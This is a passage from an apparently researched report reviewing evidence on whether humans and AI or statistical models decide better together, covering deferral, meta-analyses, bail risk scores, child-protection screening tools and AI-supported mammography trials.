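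*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tests deferral in detail using a complex model. People and an AI rater judged the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini language models. The AI rater divided each sentence into claims, searched the web for evidence and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted answers and took the most common verdict. They measured its confidence as the share of the remaining answers that agreed with that verdict.

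| Who judged the sentences | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI rater | 87.7% |
| AI rater if confident, otherwise people | 89.3% |
| AI rater if confident, otherwise people who saw its evidence | 91.3% |

People took over when the AI rater's confidence was 62 per cent or lower, which happened for 280 sentences. On those, the majority vote was right 71.3 per cent of the time and the AI rater 60.5 per cent. Because these sentences made up 14.6 per cent of the total, the 10.8-point gain on them raised overall accuracy by 1.6 points.

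Accuracy improved further when people could see the web pages and quotations that the AI rater had found. This evidence helped them when the AI rater was right and did no harm when it was wrong. When people also saw the rater's reasoning and verdict, they did worse than unaided people on the sentences the rater had got wrong.

The researchers chose the 62 per cent limit using the same sentences they tested it on, which probably overstates the gain somewhat. Practice may also explain part of the further improvement, because people from the earlier rounds could take part in the round with evidence. In a later round, when unaided individuals had improved from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent, the evidence no longer made a significant difference.

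Two later studies by overlapping teams, again with language models, found much smaller gains. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) set the limits for deferral on separate cases. Deferral raised accuracy only from 68.9 to 69.3 per cent, partly because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, compared people's and language models' answers to 3,957 questions related to AI safety. On 12.7 per cent of the questions, the majority vote of three people was right and the model was wrong, so always choosing correctly between them would have scored 78.0 per cent, compared with 65.3 per cent for the model alone. The researchers tried 260 combinations of data set, confidence measure and pairing of person and model. Even with the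 best-performing rule for each, the results averaged 0.3 points below those of the person or model alone, whichever was better. People and models made different mistakes, but the confidence scores seldom showed whose answer was right.

### Narrowing the options

A model can give the person a short list of answers to choose from. Suppose a patient's symptoms have six possible causes and a regression gives each one a probability. The hospital takes 99 past patients with a confirmed diagnosis, notes the probability the model gave to each one's true cause, and finds the fifth-lowest, say 0.08. For a new patient, it lists every cause with a probability of at least 0.08, and the doctor chooses from the list. If new patients resemble past ones, the list will include the true cause at least 95 per cent of the time. Statisticians call the list a prediction set and the method conformal prediction.

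The doctor can then concentrate on two or three causes. But if she has to choose from the list, she can't correct the model when the true cause is missing. For yes-or-no decisions such as bail, the method is the same as ordinary deferral, because the model's answer stands unless the list contains both answers, in which case the judge decides.

Shorter lists don't necessarily help people catch a model's errors. Xu and colleagues took the questions on which their language model was least confident and showed people the two answers it rated most likely, with explanations. People's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, just above the model's 37.7. Most of the gain came from questions the model had got right. Shi and colleagues showed people up to three answers in random order. On two of their data sets, when the model's top answer was wrong but another answer on the list was right, people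 who chose from the list picked the right one only 11 and 16 per cent of the time. Neither team built its lists to include the right answer at a guaranteed rate.

### What carries over to simple models?

The formulas for weighting and deferral apply to any kind of model, but the percentages from the language-model studies don't. The AI rater's confidence resembles the share of votes in an ensemble, but three simple models can only agree or split two to one. Their average probability, or a points score's distance from the cut-off, gives a finer measure of confidence. An organisation can use past cases to check whether that measure separates right predictions from wrong ones.

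The bigger difference is that the people in the DeepMind study could look up the answer on the web, so a sentence that was hard for the AI rater might be easy for them. A judge can't look up whether a defendant will come to court, so she may do no better than the score on cases near its cut-off. Deferral is more promising when the reviewer can get new information, for example by phoning the defendant's employer.

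The closest example with simple models is the emergency-room analysis by Alur and colleagues. Deferring only the middle group of patients to physicians missed too many serious cases, so a hospital would have to consider the harm from each kind of error, as well as accuracy, when choosing which patients to defer. A court would first have to show that its judges predict better than the score on the cases it planned to defer to them. The bail study by Angelova and colleagues gives little reason to assume that they do.

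## Do humans and models together outperform either alone in controlled studies?

Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on people who work with AI systems. In most of those that also measured the system's performance alone, a person sees the system's answer and then decides. On average, these people do better than people without a system, but worse than whichever of the two, person or system, does better alone. In a smaller group of studies, a formula combines the two judgements, and the results are somewhat more encouraging.

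### The average result

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, looked for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. They found 106 such experiments in 74 papers, with 370 separate results. To compare tasks as different as classifying images and predicting house prices, they converted each result to a measure called Hedges' g:

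g = (average score of the combination − average score of the comparison group) / standard deviation of the scores

A small correction, left out here, stops small samples from exaggerating the difference. A g of 0 means the combination did the same as the comparison group, and a g of 1 means it did one standard deviation better.

On average, people with an AI system did better than people alone (g = 0.64), which is augmentation, but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23), so there was no synergy. Suppose that people alone get 70 answers out of 100 right, with a standard deviation of 10. People with the AI system would then get about 76 right, and the better party alone would get about 79. The earlier example of 100 release decisions had almost the same pattern.

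The results varied a great deal, and chance differences between samples account for only about 2 per cent of the variation in the comparison with the better party. The average is therefore a poor forecast for any particular court or hospital. Two features of the experiments explain some of the variation:

| Experiments | g against the better party | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
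| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Human better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI system better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

In a decision task, people choose from a fixed set of options, such as whether to set bail or release a defendant. In a creation task, they produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain on creation tasks comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task is statistically significant.

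Showing people the system's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average. The person had the final say in more than 95 per cent of the set-ups. Only three experiments decided in advance which parts of the task each party would do. Their average g was 0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so they are weak evidence either way.

The figure of 0.64 is probably too high. Less precise experiments tended to report larger gains over the human alone, which suggests that some studies with small or no gains went unpublished. Vaccaro and colleagues found no such pattern when they compared the combination with whichever of the human or the model did better alone.

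### Why does it matter who is stronger?

One of the experiments used the same set-up for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI system alone 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. In classifying images of birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the system alone 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the system.

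The pattern could also arise without any such skill. Suppose someone estimating a number always gives her own view 70 per cent of the weight and the model's answer 30 per cent. As in the earlier weighting example, one party's errors have a standard deviation of 1 and the other's 1.5, with an error correlation of 0.3. If she is the weaker party, her error variance falls from 2.25 to 1.38, but the model alone would have had 1, so the result is augmentation without synergy. If she is the stronger party, her error variance falls from 1 to 0.88, which is synergy. The results differ because the fixed weight she gives herself is nearly right only when she is the stronger party.

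Simple models usually match or beat experts, and a reviewer who sees their outputs typically has to choose between fixed options. In both respects, the design resembles the experiments in which the human and model together did worse than the model alone. When the AI system was stronger than the human, however, the combination still beat the human alone by an average g of 0.74, so a reviewer who must decide anyway has a lot to gain from a good model. Many of the experiments measured only overall accuracy, so they could miss the value of a person who prevents rare but very serious errors.

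Most of the AI systems in these experiments weren't generative, so they were closer to risk scores than to chatbots. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes them as often simple systems that sort cases into categories. But such a system can still be a neural network that nobody could work through by hand. The search may also have missed research on points scores, because it started from abstracts that mentioned AI, machine learning or deep learning.

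### Did participants have a chance to learn?

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the 2024 average is too pessimistic. They re-examined the same 74 papers and found that a typical study had one session, no practice and about 30 cases. Participants learned the correct answer after each case in only 10 of the 74. In the others, they had little opportunity to find out how good the AI system was, or how good they were themselves.

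Humans and models together, compared with the better of the two alone, had an average g of 0.12 with this feedback and −0.17 without it. The difference was larger in experiments that also explained the system's answers, where g was 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. An explanation may help people only if they can check whether answers with that kind of explanation turn out to be right. This could be why explanations seemed to make no difference in the original analysis.

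The evidence is tentative because neither positive figure is clearly different from zero, and the 0.30 figure comes from 24 results. No study compared people who got feedback with otherwise identical people who didn't, so something else about those experiments may explain the difference.

Even if Berger and colleagues are right, many reviewers in high-stakes jobs work under conditions like those in the studies that gave participants no feedback. A bail judge may wait months to learn whether someone she released came to court, and an analyst who warns of mass killings waits a year or two for an outcome.

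### The 2026 update on generative AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have since built an automated version of their 2024 study, covering generative AI such as chatbots. Their paper *AutoAnalysis* (2026) describes how AI agents find studies, extract the numbers, and repeat the process as new studies appear. The October 2026 run covered 420 papers and 1,955 results.

Its results resemble those from 2024, although the two sets of studies hardly overlap. People with generative AI did better than people alone (average g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (average g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results in 54 experiments, because most of the studies didn't measure the AI system alone. Without the eight most unusual experiments, it shrinks to −0.20, which is still clearly negative.

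Health care shows a similar pattern. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a meta-analysis of 52 studies in which AI generally improved clinicians' performance. However, clinicians and AI together beat both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected.

The update excludes simple predictive models and rule-based decision aids, so it can't include a study of a bail score. The 2024 study is older but closer to the design this report considers.

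The automation also adds uncertainty. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check. A second agent, built on another developer's language model, agreed with 90 per cent of the decisions based on abstracts and 83 per cent of those based on full papers. It found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes for the 30 papers whose numbers it checked. But different language models often make the same errors, so both agents could have misread the same study.

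Experiments that divided the work between the person and the AI system had better results than the rest, whether the pair was compared with the human alone or with the better of the two working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this finding as exploratory. They tested many features one at a time without correcting for the number of tests, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed from the rest in other ways.

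### COVID-19 forecasts

In the next three studies, people made their predictions without a model's advice, and a formula combined their predictions with the models'. McAndrew, Codi and colleagues (2022), in *Chimeric forecasting*, combined predictions from 46 computational models of the COVID-19 epidemic with forecasts from people on two online platforms, Metaculus and Good Judgment Open. Some models were standard statistical ones that project past counts forward, while others were deep neural networks. Once a month from January to June 2021, the models and the people predicted how many new cases and deaths the United States would record in a particular week, two or three weeks ahead.

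Each forecast gave a middle estimate and a range around it, and the formula took a weighted average of these numbers. For example, with equal weights, middle estimates of 400,000 and 500,000 cases combine to give 450,000. McAndrew and colleagues scored the forecasts with a measure that works like an average error and also penalises ranges that are too wide or miss the outcome.

Adding human forecasts to the models improved predictions of cases but not of deaths. The researchers think the models had an advantage on deaths because they used reported cases, which rise before deaths do. The human forecasters got no indication from the questions that cases were useful for predicting deaths.

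The improvement on cases is weak evidence. People missed the deadline for 71 per cent of their possible forecasts, and the models for 34 per cent, so the researchers tried several ways of filling the gaps. The best version lowered the average error score by about 6,100 cases, which was statistically significant. The simplest version, which gave equal weight to everyone with a complete record, lowered it by about 2,800, which could be chance. With so many versions and only six case forecasts, one version could easily have reached significance by luck.

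The result may not be synergy either. Synergy requires the combination to beat whichever of the crowd and the models did better, but the main test compared it only with the models. The crowd may have been better, since its median estimate of cases was closer to the truth more often than the models' was.

### Predictions of reoffending

Tan, Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions*, looked for synergy between people and COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. Outsiders can't read its formula, so it isn't a simple model in the strict sense, but a few facts about a defendant, mainly age and number of prior offences, are enough to predict its scores. The human predictions came from an earlier study. For each of 1,000 defendants, 20 online workers read a few facts and predicted whether the defendant would reoffend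 within two years. Tan and colleagues combined each set of 20 answers into one score.

The human score had an AUC of 0.72 and COMPAS had 0.71. The best formula, a weighted average of the two, reached 0.74, but this gain was within the margin of error. Picking one of the two scores at random did almost as well, at 0.72 or 0.73.

There seemed to be room for a larger gain. COMPAS and the people were both right about 49 per cent of defendants and both wrong about 19 per cent, and each was right about a further 16 per cent that the other got wrong. Someone who always knew which to believe would have been right about 81 per cent, compared with roughly 65 per cent for either alone. These figures imply a correlation of only about 0.3 between their errors.

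However, low error correlation is of little use without a way to tell which prediction is right. Two yes-or-no predictions can't form a majority when they disagree, so a formula needs other information to choose between them. The defendants on whom the predictions disagreed were similar to the others in age and criminal record. For these disputed cases, the best formula had an AUC of only 0.60, and a formula that used the human score and the defendant's details without COMPAS had 0.59. Shi and colleagues had the same problem with language models.

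The people in this study also had no information beyond a short list of recorded facts, so the study provides little evidence about what a judge's extra knowledge is worth. It does show that adding a second opinion based on the same few facts isn't enough.

### Diagnoses of written cases

The clearest evidence that humans and models do better together than either alone comes from medicine, and it involves very complex models. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) used 2,133 written cases from an online platform where doctors practise diagnosis. Physicians had submitted 40,762 answers, each with one diagnosis or a ranked list. The researchers gave the same cases to five large language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and asked each for its five most likely diagnoses.

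The formula combines the lists by giving each diagnosis one point for first place, half a point for second, a third of a point for third and so on. It multiplies the points from each source by a weight based on that source's accuracy, then adds them up. The researchers set the weights on one-fifth of the cases and tested them on the rest. All physicians shared one weight, because many had diagnosed only a few cases.

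Suppose a physician with a weight of 1 lists pneumonia first and a blood clot in the lung second, and a model with a weight of 1.2 lists the clot first and heart failure second. The clot gets 0.5 + 1.2 = 1.7 points, pneumonia gets 1 and heart failure gets 0.6, so the clot comes first.

Four of the five language models beat the average physician, and the ensemble of all five beat 85 per cent of physicians. Adding one physician still improved the accuracy of each model and of the ensemble. The improvement was smallest for the best model, which is consistent with the earlier weighting formula. Groups that combined physicians and language models did better than groups of either alone.

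Physicians helped because they made different mistakes from the language models. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34 to 54 per cent of cases, depending on the model. A single physician had listed it in 30 to 38 per cent of those cases. The models were also more likely to agree with one another than with a physician, especially when they were wrong.

Agreement is also much stronger evidence that an answer is correct in an open-ended diagnosis than in a yes-or-no decision such as bail. There are thousands of possible diagnoses, so diagnosticians who are wrong tend to give different answers, while those who are right give the same one. If two diagnosticians are both wrong and each picks at random from 20 plausible alternatives, they name the same one only 5 per cent of the time. In a bail decision, two parties who are both wrong always agree because there is only one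 wrong answer.

The platform's editors may have preferred instructive cases to very common or very rare ones, and Zöller and colleagues regard the gains they measured as an upper limit on what a clinic could expect. The language models are also several generations old, and physicians may add less to stronger ones.

### Why can formulas do better than advice?

A person who receives a model's advice decides case by case how much weight to give it, often without knowing how accurate the model is. A formula that combines the two judgements can take its weights from past outcomes. If the person or the model turns out to be much less accurate, the formula can give almost no weight to that judgement, so the combination is seldom much less accurate than the better of the two. In the three formula studies, people also judged without seeing the models' advice, which avoids anchoring.

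Part of the success comes from combining several people's judgements. In the diagnosis study, a single physician's list omitted the correct diagnosis in 49 per cent of cases, but the combined list of five physicians omitted it in only 22 per cent. The reoffending study used 20 people per defendant, and the COVID-19 study drew on nearly 400 forecasters. A court with one judge per case would not get this benefit, however it combined the judge's view with a model's.

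Berger and colleagues write that synergy is well documented whenever a statistical method combines independent human and AI judgements. This claim is too strong, because the reoffending study found no clear gain and the predictions of COVID-19 deaths didn't improve. The three studies also didn't test giving people the models' answers as advice on the same cases, so the better results may come partly from the tasks and the people, not only from the statistical method.

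### How close are these studies to the design?

None of these studies tests a combination of several simple models and a human reviewer. The COVID-19 study used an ensemble, but many of its models were complex and no reviewer saw their outputs before deciding. The reoffending study used one commercial tool and no judges, and the diagnosis study used language models. The bail judges studied by Angelova and colleagues saw two points-based scores, but each score predicted a different outcome.

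A direct test would compare the reviewer alone, the ensemble alone and the two together on the same kind of case. Very few studies, if any, have done this with simple models that predict the same outcome. The next section covers trials in working institutions, which are more realistic than these experiments but harder to interpret.

The best current guide is the 2024 result for decisions where the model outperforms the human. It suggests that reviewers who see a good ensemble's outputs will probably do better than they would without them, but worse than the ensemble alone.

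## What happened when courts, child-protection agencies and hospitals used such designs?

Field trials of statistical models in high-stakes decisions have had mixed results. A points score in a Wisconsin court changed some bail decisions but had no measurable effect on defendants' later behaviour. In a child-protection agency, children had fewer injuries when workers could see a risk score. Swedish radiologists found more breast cancers, with less work, when a complex model sorted the images first. These trials tested only similar designs, because none gave a reviewer several simple models of the same outcome.

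### Outcomes that nobody sees

In most laboratory experiments, the researchers know the right answer to every case, but courts, child-protection agencies and hospitals learn it only for some. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Because of it, Jung and colleagues and Angelova and colleagues had to estimate how some defendants would have behaved on release. An agency finds out whether a family needed help mainly by investigating, and a hospital usually confirms a cancer only if it recalls the woman for more tests.

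Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants, and following a score would have meant releasing 80, including 65 of the judge's 70. If 8 of those 65 miss court, the total number of missed appearances under the score could be anything from 8 to 23, because the judge detained the other 15 and nobody knows whether they would have appeared. The institution could find out by letting the score decide a random share of cases, but law or policy often requires a human decision.

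Randomly choosing the cases in which the judge sees the score solves part of the problem. The two sets of cases should then contain the same share of people who would behave if released, although nobody knows what that share is. Each of these people gets either a correct release or an unnecessary bail, so

change in unnecessary bail = −(change in correct releases)

A court can tell whether a score helps a judge by comparing how many people the judge correctly releases with and without it. If the judge correctly releases 63 people in every 100 with the score and 60 without it, using the score spares three people in every 100 from unnecessary bail. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) take this approach in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, assuming that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision.

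The researchers can calculate only a range of possible results for the score alone. When the judge released someone for whom the score recommended bail, the outcome shows whether bail would have been unnecessary. When the judge set bail although the score recommended release, no one knows what would have happened after release. The researchers calculate the best and worst results that those missing outcomes allow, using both sets of cases to narrow the range. The range tends to be narrower when the judge agrees with the score more often.

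### The Public Safety Assessment in Dane County

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a simple model that assigns points based on a defendant's age, current charge and criminal history, but not race or gender. It gives one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent crime. A separate formula combines these with local policy to recommend cash bail or a signature bond, which is release without paying anything. The three outputs predict different things, so they aren't an ensemble.

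Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the PSA from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. In a random half of first hearings, the court official deciding on bail and the lawyers on both sides saw the scores and the recommendation. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) write in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* that, as far as they know, this was the first real-world randomised trial of algorithmic risk scores for judges. Experiments in Manhattan and Philadelphia decades earlier had tested bail guidelines.

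Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests, about 40 per cent of the cases in the trial. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| | Judge without the PSA | Judge with the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decisions that matched the recommendation | 70% | 76% |
| Decisions to set cash bail | 25% | 26% |
| Released when the PSA recommended cash bail | 57% | 48% |
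| Set cash bail when the PSA recommended release | 15% | 11% |

The judge's decisions moved slightly towards the recommendations, but the shifts towards harsher and more lenient decisions nearly cancelled out, so the number of people given cash bail hardly changed. Even when shown the PSA, the judge rejected almost half of the harsh recommendations but few of the lenient ones. Angelova and colleagues found nearly the same pattern of overrides in their observational study of bail.

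Seeing the PSA did not significantly change the judge's error rate for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes, so the trial found no augmentation. Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for a rule that would show the judge the PSA only when it helped. The best rule they found showed the PSA only when both numerical scores were fairly high and the violence flag was on. It lowered errors on new crimes by just one case in 100.

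### Was the judge better than the score?

In the version published in the journal *PNAS* in 2025, Ben-Michael and colleagues also conclude that the PSA alone would have done worse than the judge. It would have set unnecessary bail more often, especially for non-white defendants. They got a similar result when they gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, a large language model, and asked it to decide.

The PSA's apparent disadvantage against the judge depends on the outcome and on how heavily each error is weighted. For missed court dates, the judge was clearly better only if an unnecessary bail is considered at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. For violent crime, the judge was clearly better even if an unnecessary bail is considered only 0.35 times as bad as a violent crime by someone released. No weighting between 0.01 and 100 clearly favoured the PSA.

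The result for violent crime is weak evidence about whether the judge or the PSA formula is better at spotting dangerous people. About 5 per cent of defendants in the data went on to commit a new violent offence, and this calculation assumes the figure would have been the same if the court had released everyone. The formula recommended cash bail for 36 people in every 100, so even if it had picked out all five violent offenders, it would have been wrong about the other 31. The judge working alone set cash bail for 25. Even if none of them had been violent and the judge had released all five offenders, the judge would have been wrong about only 30. With both kinds of error weighted equally, the judge was certain to make fewer errors because the judge set bail less often.

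This may explain why most judges did worse than the score in the study by Angelova and colleagues, which compared judges and the score at the same release rate to remove the effect of strictness. The Dane County analysis instead compares the judge with a recommendation, which depends partly on local policy. A county could make that recommendation more lenient without changing the PSA's scoring.

### Did anything change for defendants?

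The trial's final report found little reason to use the PSA in its current form. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, report that decisions shifted modestly towards the recommendations. Among defendants who scored 5 for new crime, for example, 45 per cent got a signature bond when the judge saw the PSA, compared with 58 per cent when the judge didn't. Most of the drop in signature bonds was offset by more bail of $500 or less.

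However, 28 per cent of defendants in the group with the PSA committed a new crime, compared with 27 per cent in the group without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The groups also didn't differ significantly in missed court dates, new violent crimes, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

One of Griffin and colleagues' two tentative explanations is that the PSA didn't separate risky defendants from safe ones well in Dane County, since people with high scores missed court only modestly more often than those with low scores. But this comparison covers only people who spent at least a day out of jail before their case ended. If the court kept the most worrying high scorers in jail throughout, those who got out were safer than high scorers in general, and the PSA would look less predictive than it was.

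The other explanation is that bail made little difference. Griffin and colleagues estimate that only about 5 per cent of defendants would misbehave under one bail decision and not under another. The PSA raised agreement with its recommendations by about six decisions in every 100. If 5 per cent of the defendants in those six cases respond to bail, only 0.3 defendants in every 100 would behave differently, far too few for a trial of this size to detect. A more accurate model wouldn't help much either, because the bail decisions it informs would still have little effect on how defendants behave.

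### Kentucky: the effect that faded

Dane County's results are averages over two and a half years, but judges may use a score differently as it becomes familiar. Kentucky provides evidence on this. A 2011 state law made risk assessment mandatory in bail decisions, and the assessment was a short points-based checklist. Megan Stevenson, a legal scholar and economist, studied more than a million criminal cases there in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018).

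Kentucky judges changed how they set bail after the law took effect, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly. Judges then gradually returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crimes before trial also increased. Stevenson compared outcomes before and after the law, so other changes in the state's courts could explain part of what she found.

The effect faded faster in a large Texas county that introduced risk assessment overnight. Pretrial detention there fell by 8.5 per cent, but the drop didn't last beyond two months, so evaluators who stopped after eight weeks would have judged the policy a success.

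Albright's natural experiment with bail recommendations also took place in Kentucky. The recommendations changed while the risk predictions stayed the same, which suggests that a court could get quite different results from the same points score, depending on the advice it prints beside it.

The findings from Kentucky and Dane County are fairly typical of the wider evidence. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, Dyevre (2026) concludes that decision aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

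### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Child-protection agencies get more calls about possible abuse than they can investigate. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since 2016 to help staff decide which calls to investigate. AUT, the New Zealand university where one of the tool's developers works, describes it as a machine-learning tool trained to predict whether the authorities will remove a child from home. It isn't a simple model, because it uses too many facts from the county's records for a person to work through by hand.

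A call screener hears the allegation, looks up the family's history and sees a risk score from 1 to 20. The screener then either screens the call in, which sends a social worker to investigate, or screens it out.

A software fault made it possible to test how far the screeners relied on the score. For some calls, the tool had miscalculated inputs about the family's past contact with the agency, so the screener saw a score that was too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) later compared the score on the screen with the one the tool should have shown. Screeners were more likely to screen in a call if its score was too low. They couldn't have known the correct score, so they must have had other evidence that the family was at greater risk.

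The screeners seem to have found the correct history in the county's data systems. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, which summarises the study, notes that they could see it there. This made the study a favourable test of human review, because a reviewer who sees only the same faulty input as the model is much less likely to notice the error.

The outcomes suggest that the screeners often chose well. Among screened-in calls with a score between 11 and 15 that should have been higher, the agency offered services to more than half of the families. But this counts only families that a screener chose to investigate, and screeners may have passed over others whose scores were also too low.

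The same gap affects the county's results before and after it introduced the tool:

| Result of investigation | Before the tool | After the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Family accepted for services | 18% | 21% |
| Linked to a case already open | 19% | 23% |
| Not accepted for services | 63% | 56% |

Fewer investigations ended without any services, which suggests that screeners were choosing calls better. But the table leaves out children who needed help and whose calls the screeners turned away, so a screener could improve these percentages by investigating only the most obvious cases. The percentages also depend on social workers' decisions to open cases, which don't directly measure harm to children.

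Hospital records provide a more independent check, because an injured child goes to hospital whether or not the agency investigated. AUT reports that children the tool rated high-risk were also much more likely to end up in hospital for injuries, abuse or self-harm. The tool therefore detects more than the agency's habits about which children to remove, but this finding doesn't show that using it makes children safer.

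### Did the workers reduce racial disparities?

A model trained on child-protection records, like one trained on arrest records, may overstate the risk for Black families if agencies watch them more closely. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, studied four years of decisions in Allegheny County. The gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated was 9 percentage points with workers deciding, and would have been 20 points if the agency had followed the tool alone. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) attributes the reduction to workers who overrode erroneous decisions.

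The researchers could calculate the gap under the tool alone without seeing any outcomes, by applying a cut-off to the recorded scores and counting who would have been investigated. But a smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean more accurate decisions. To tell whether the workers prevented unjustified investigations or missed children in danger, the researchers would have needed to know what would have happened under decisions the county never made.

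Cheng and colleagues compare workers who have the tool with the tool alone. In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, accepted in 2026, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan examine how giving workers the score affects disparities. Their work on the Allegheny tool suggests that disparities shrink when workers have the score, although two of the three researchers had already worked on the tool. The studies do not conflict, because a score that would produce a large disparity if used alone may still help workers who correct for its faults.

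### A randomised trial in child protection

The most encouraging result from child protection comes from *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a trial of a similar tool. It randomised whether workers had access to an algorithm's risk score when they decided which reports to investigate. Randomising avoids the main weakness of a before-and-after comparison, which is that staff, policies and the mix of calls may also have changed.

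Access to the algorithm reduced hospital visits related to maltreatment, particularly among disadvantaged groups, and child injuries fell by 29 per cent. The agency also investigated fewer Black children, and this reduction in disparities was among children with low risk scores. Grimon and Mills suggest that workers may have started from a low score instead of a stereotype, and so compared a low-scoring Black child with other low-scoring children. They warn that a tool may not have this effect where workers have different beliefs and training.

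At every level of the score, the workers chose to investigate children at greater risk of harm, and they paid closer attention to other information that the algorithm had emphasised. If this explanation is right, the tool helped partly by directing workers' attention. An organisation that judged the tool only by how often workers agreed with it would miss that benefit.

The trial provides strong evidence of augmentation in one setting. Grimon and Mills also claim complementarity, because workers with the algorithm did better than simulated decisions by the algorithm alone. This evidence is less direct, since the algorithm did not decide any real cases without a worker. Hospital records show whether a child was injured after the agency's actual decision, but not what would have happened if the algorithm had decided differently.

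This trial found a benefit and Dane County's didn't, perhaps partly because an investigation can protect a child, while bail apparently changed few defendants' behaviour. The models, the workers and the information available to them also differed, so the two trials can't show which difference mattered.

### Mammography in Sweden

The largest of these trials, the MASAI trial of breast cancer screening in Sweden, tested a neural network that examined mammograms (X-ray images of the breast). The network was too complex for anyone to work through its calculations by hand, so the results don't show what a points score would achieve.

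Two radiologists normally read each mammogram, but radiologists are in short supply. Lund University explains that the model in the MASAI trial marked suspicious areas on the image and gave each examination a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. At least one radiologist read every examination, so the model never cleared a woman by itself.

This resembles deferral, except that every case gets some human attention and the model sets how much. The design saves labour only if most examinations are low-risk. ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that, in earlier results from the trial, radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 per cent and they detected 29 per cent more cancers.

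Finding more cancers at screening doesn't show how many the radiologists missed. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and colleagues, 2026) defines these as primary breast cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years of the last scheduled round. Waiting for them partly solves the selective labels problem, because many cancers in women who were not recalled eventually cause symptoms.

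*The Lancet* published the latest results for the two groups, shown below, in January 2026. The interval cancer rates come from HealthDay (2026), and the other two measures come from epocrates, a medical reference service.

| | Radiologists with the model | Two radiologists without it |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

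The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women, about half to each group, so the rates amount to roughly 82 interval cancers with the model and 93 without it. Chance could easily produce a gap of 11. The trial did establish that the new procedure was non-inferior, meaning that its interval cancer rate was not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. This is useful to a hospital because the procedure got at least comparable results with much less reading.

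Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening caught:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

Based on the percentages, screening caught about 338 cancers with the model and 262 without it. The higher sensitivity therefore comes mostly from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, and much less from the 11 fewer that appeared later. Most of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may have made treatment easier, but some may have grown so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman. Two years of follow-up is too short to distinguish these possibilities.

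The group with the model also had fewer large, invasive or aggressive interval cancers, according to epocrates. This is encouraging because these are the most important cancers to catch early, but each count covers only some of the 82 and 93 cases, so it is less certain than the total. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the radiologists correctly cleared, was the same in both groups, so the extra detections did not come with a higher rate of false alarms.

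Gommers and colleagues conclude that hospitals may consider adopting the procedure. Their comparison supports replacing the standard procedure with the whole package, but it doesn't show which part helped, because the radiologists with the model had both a triage system and marks on the image, and no group had only one of them. The trial also had no group in which the model decided alone, so it can't show whether the model and radiologists together do better than the model alone. Even if the researchers applied the model's scores to all the women afterwards, they would not know whether a suspicious image that no radiologist acted on contained a slow-growing cancer that had yet to be diagnosed.

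## What is automation bias, and how large is it?

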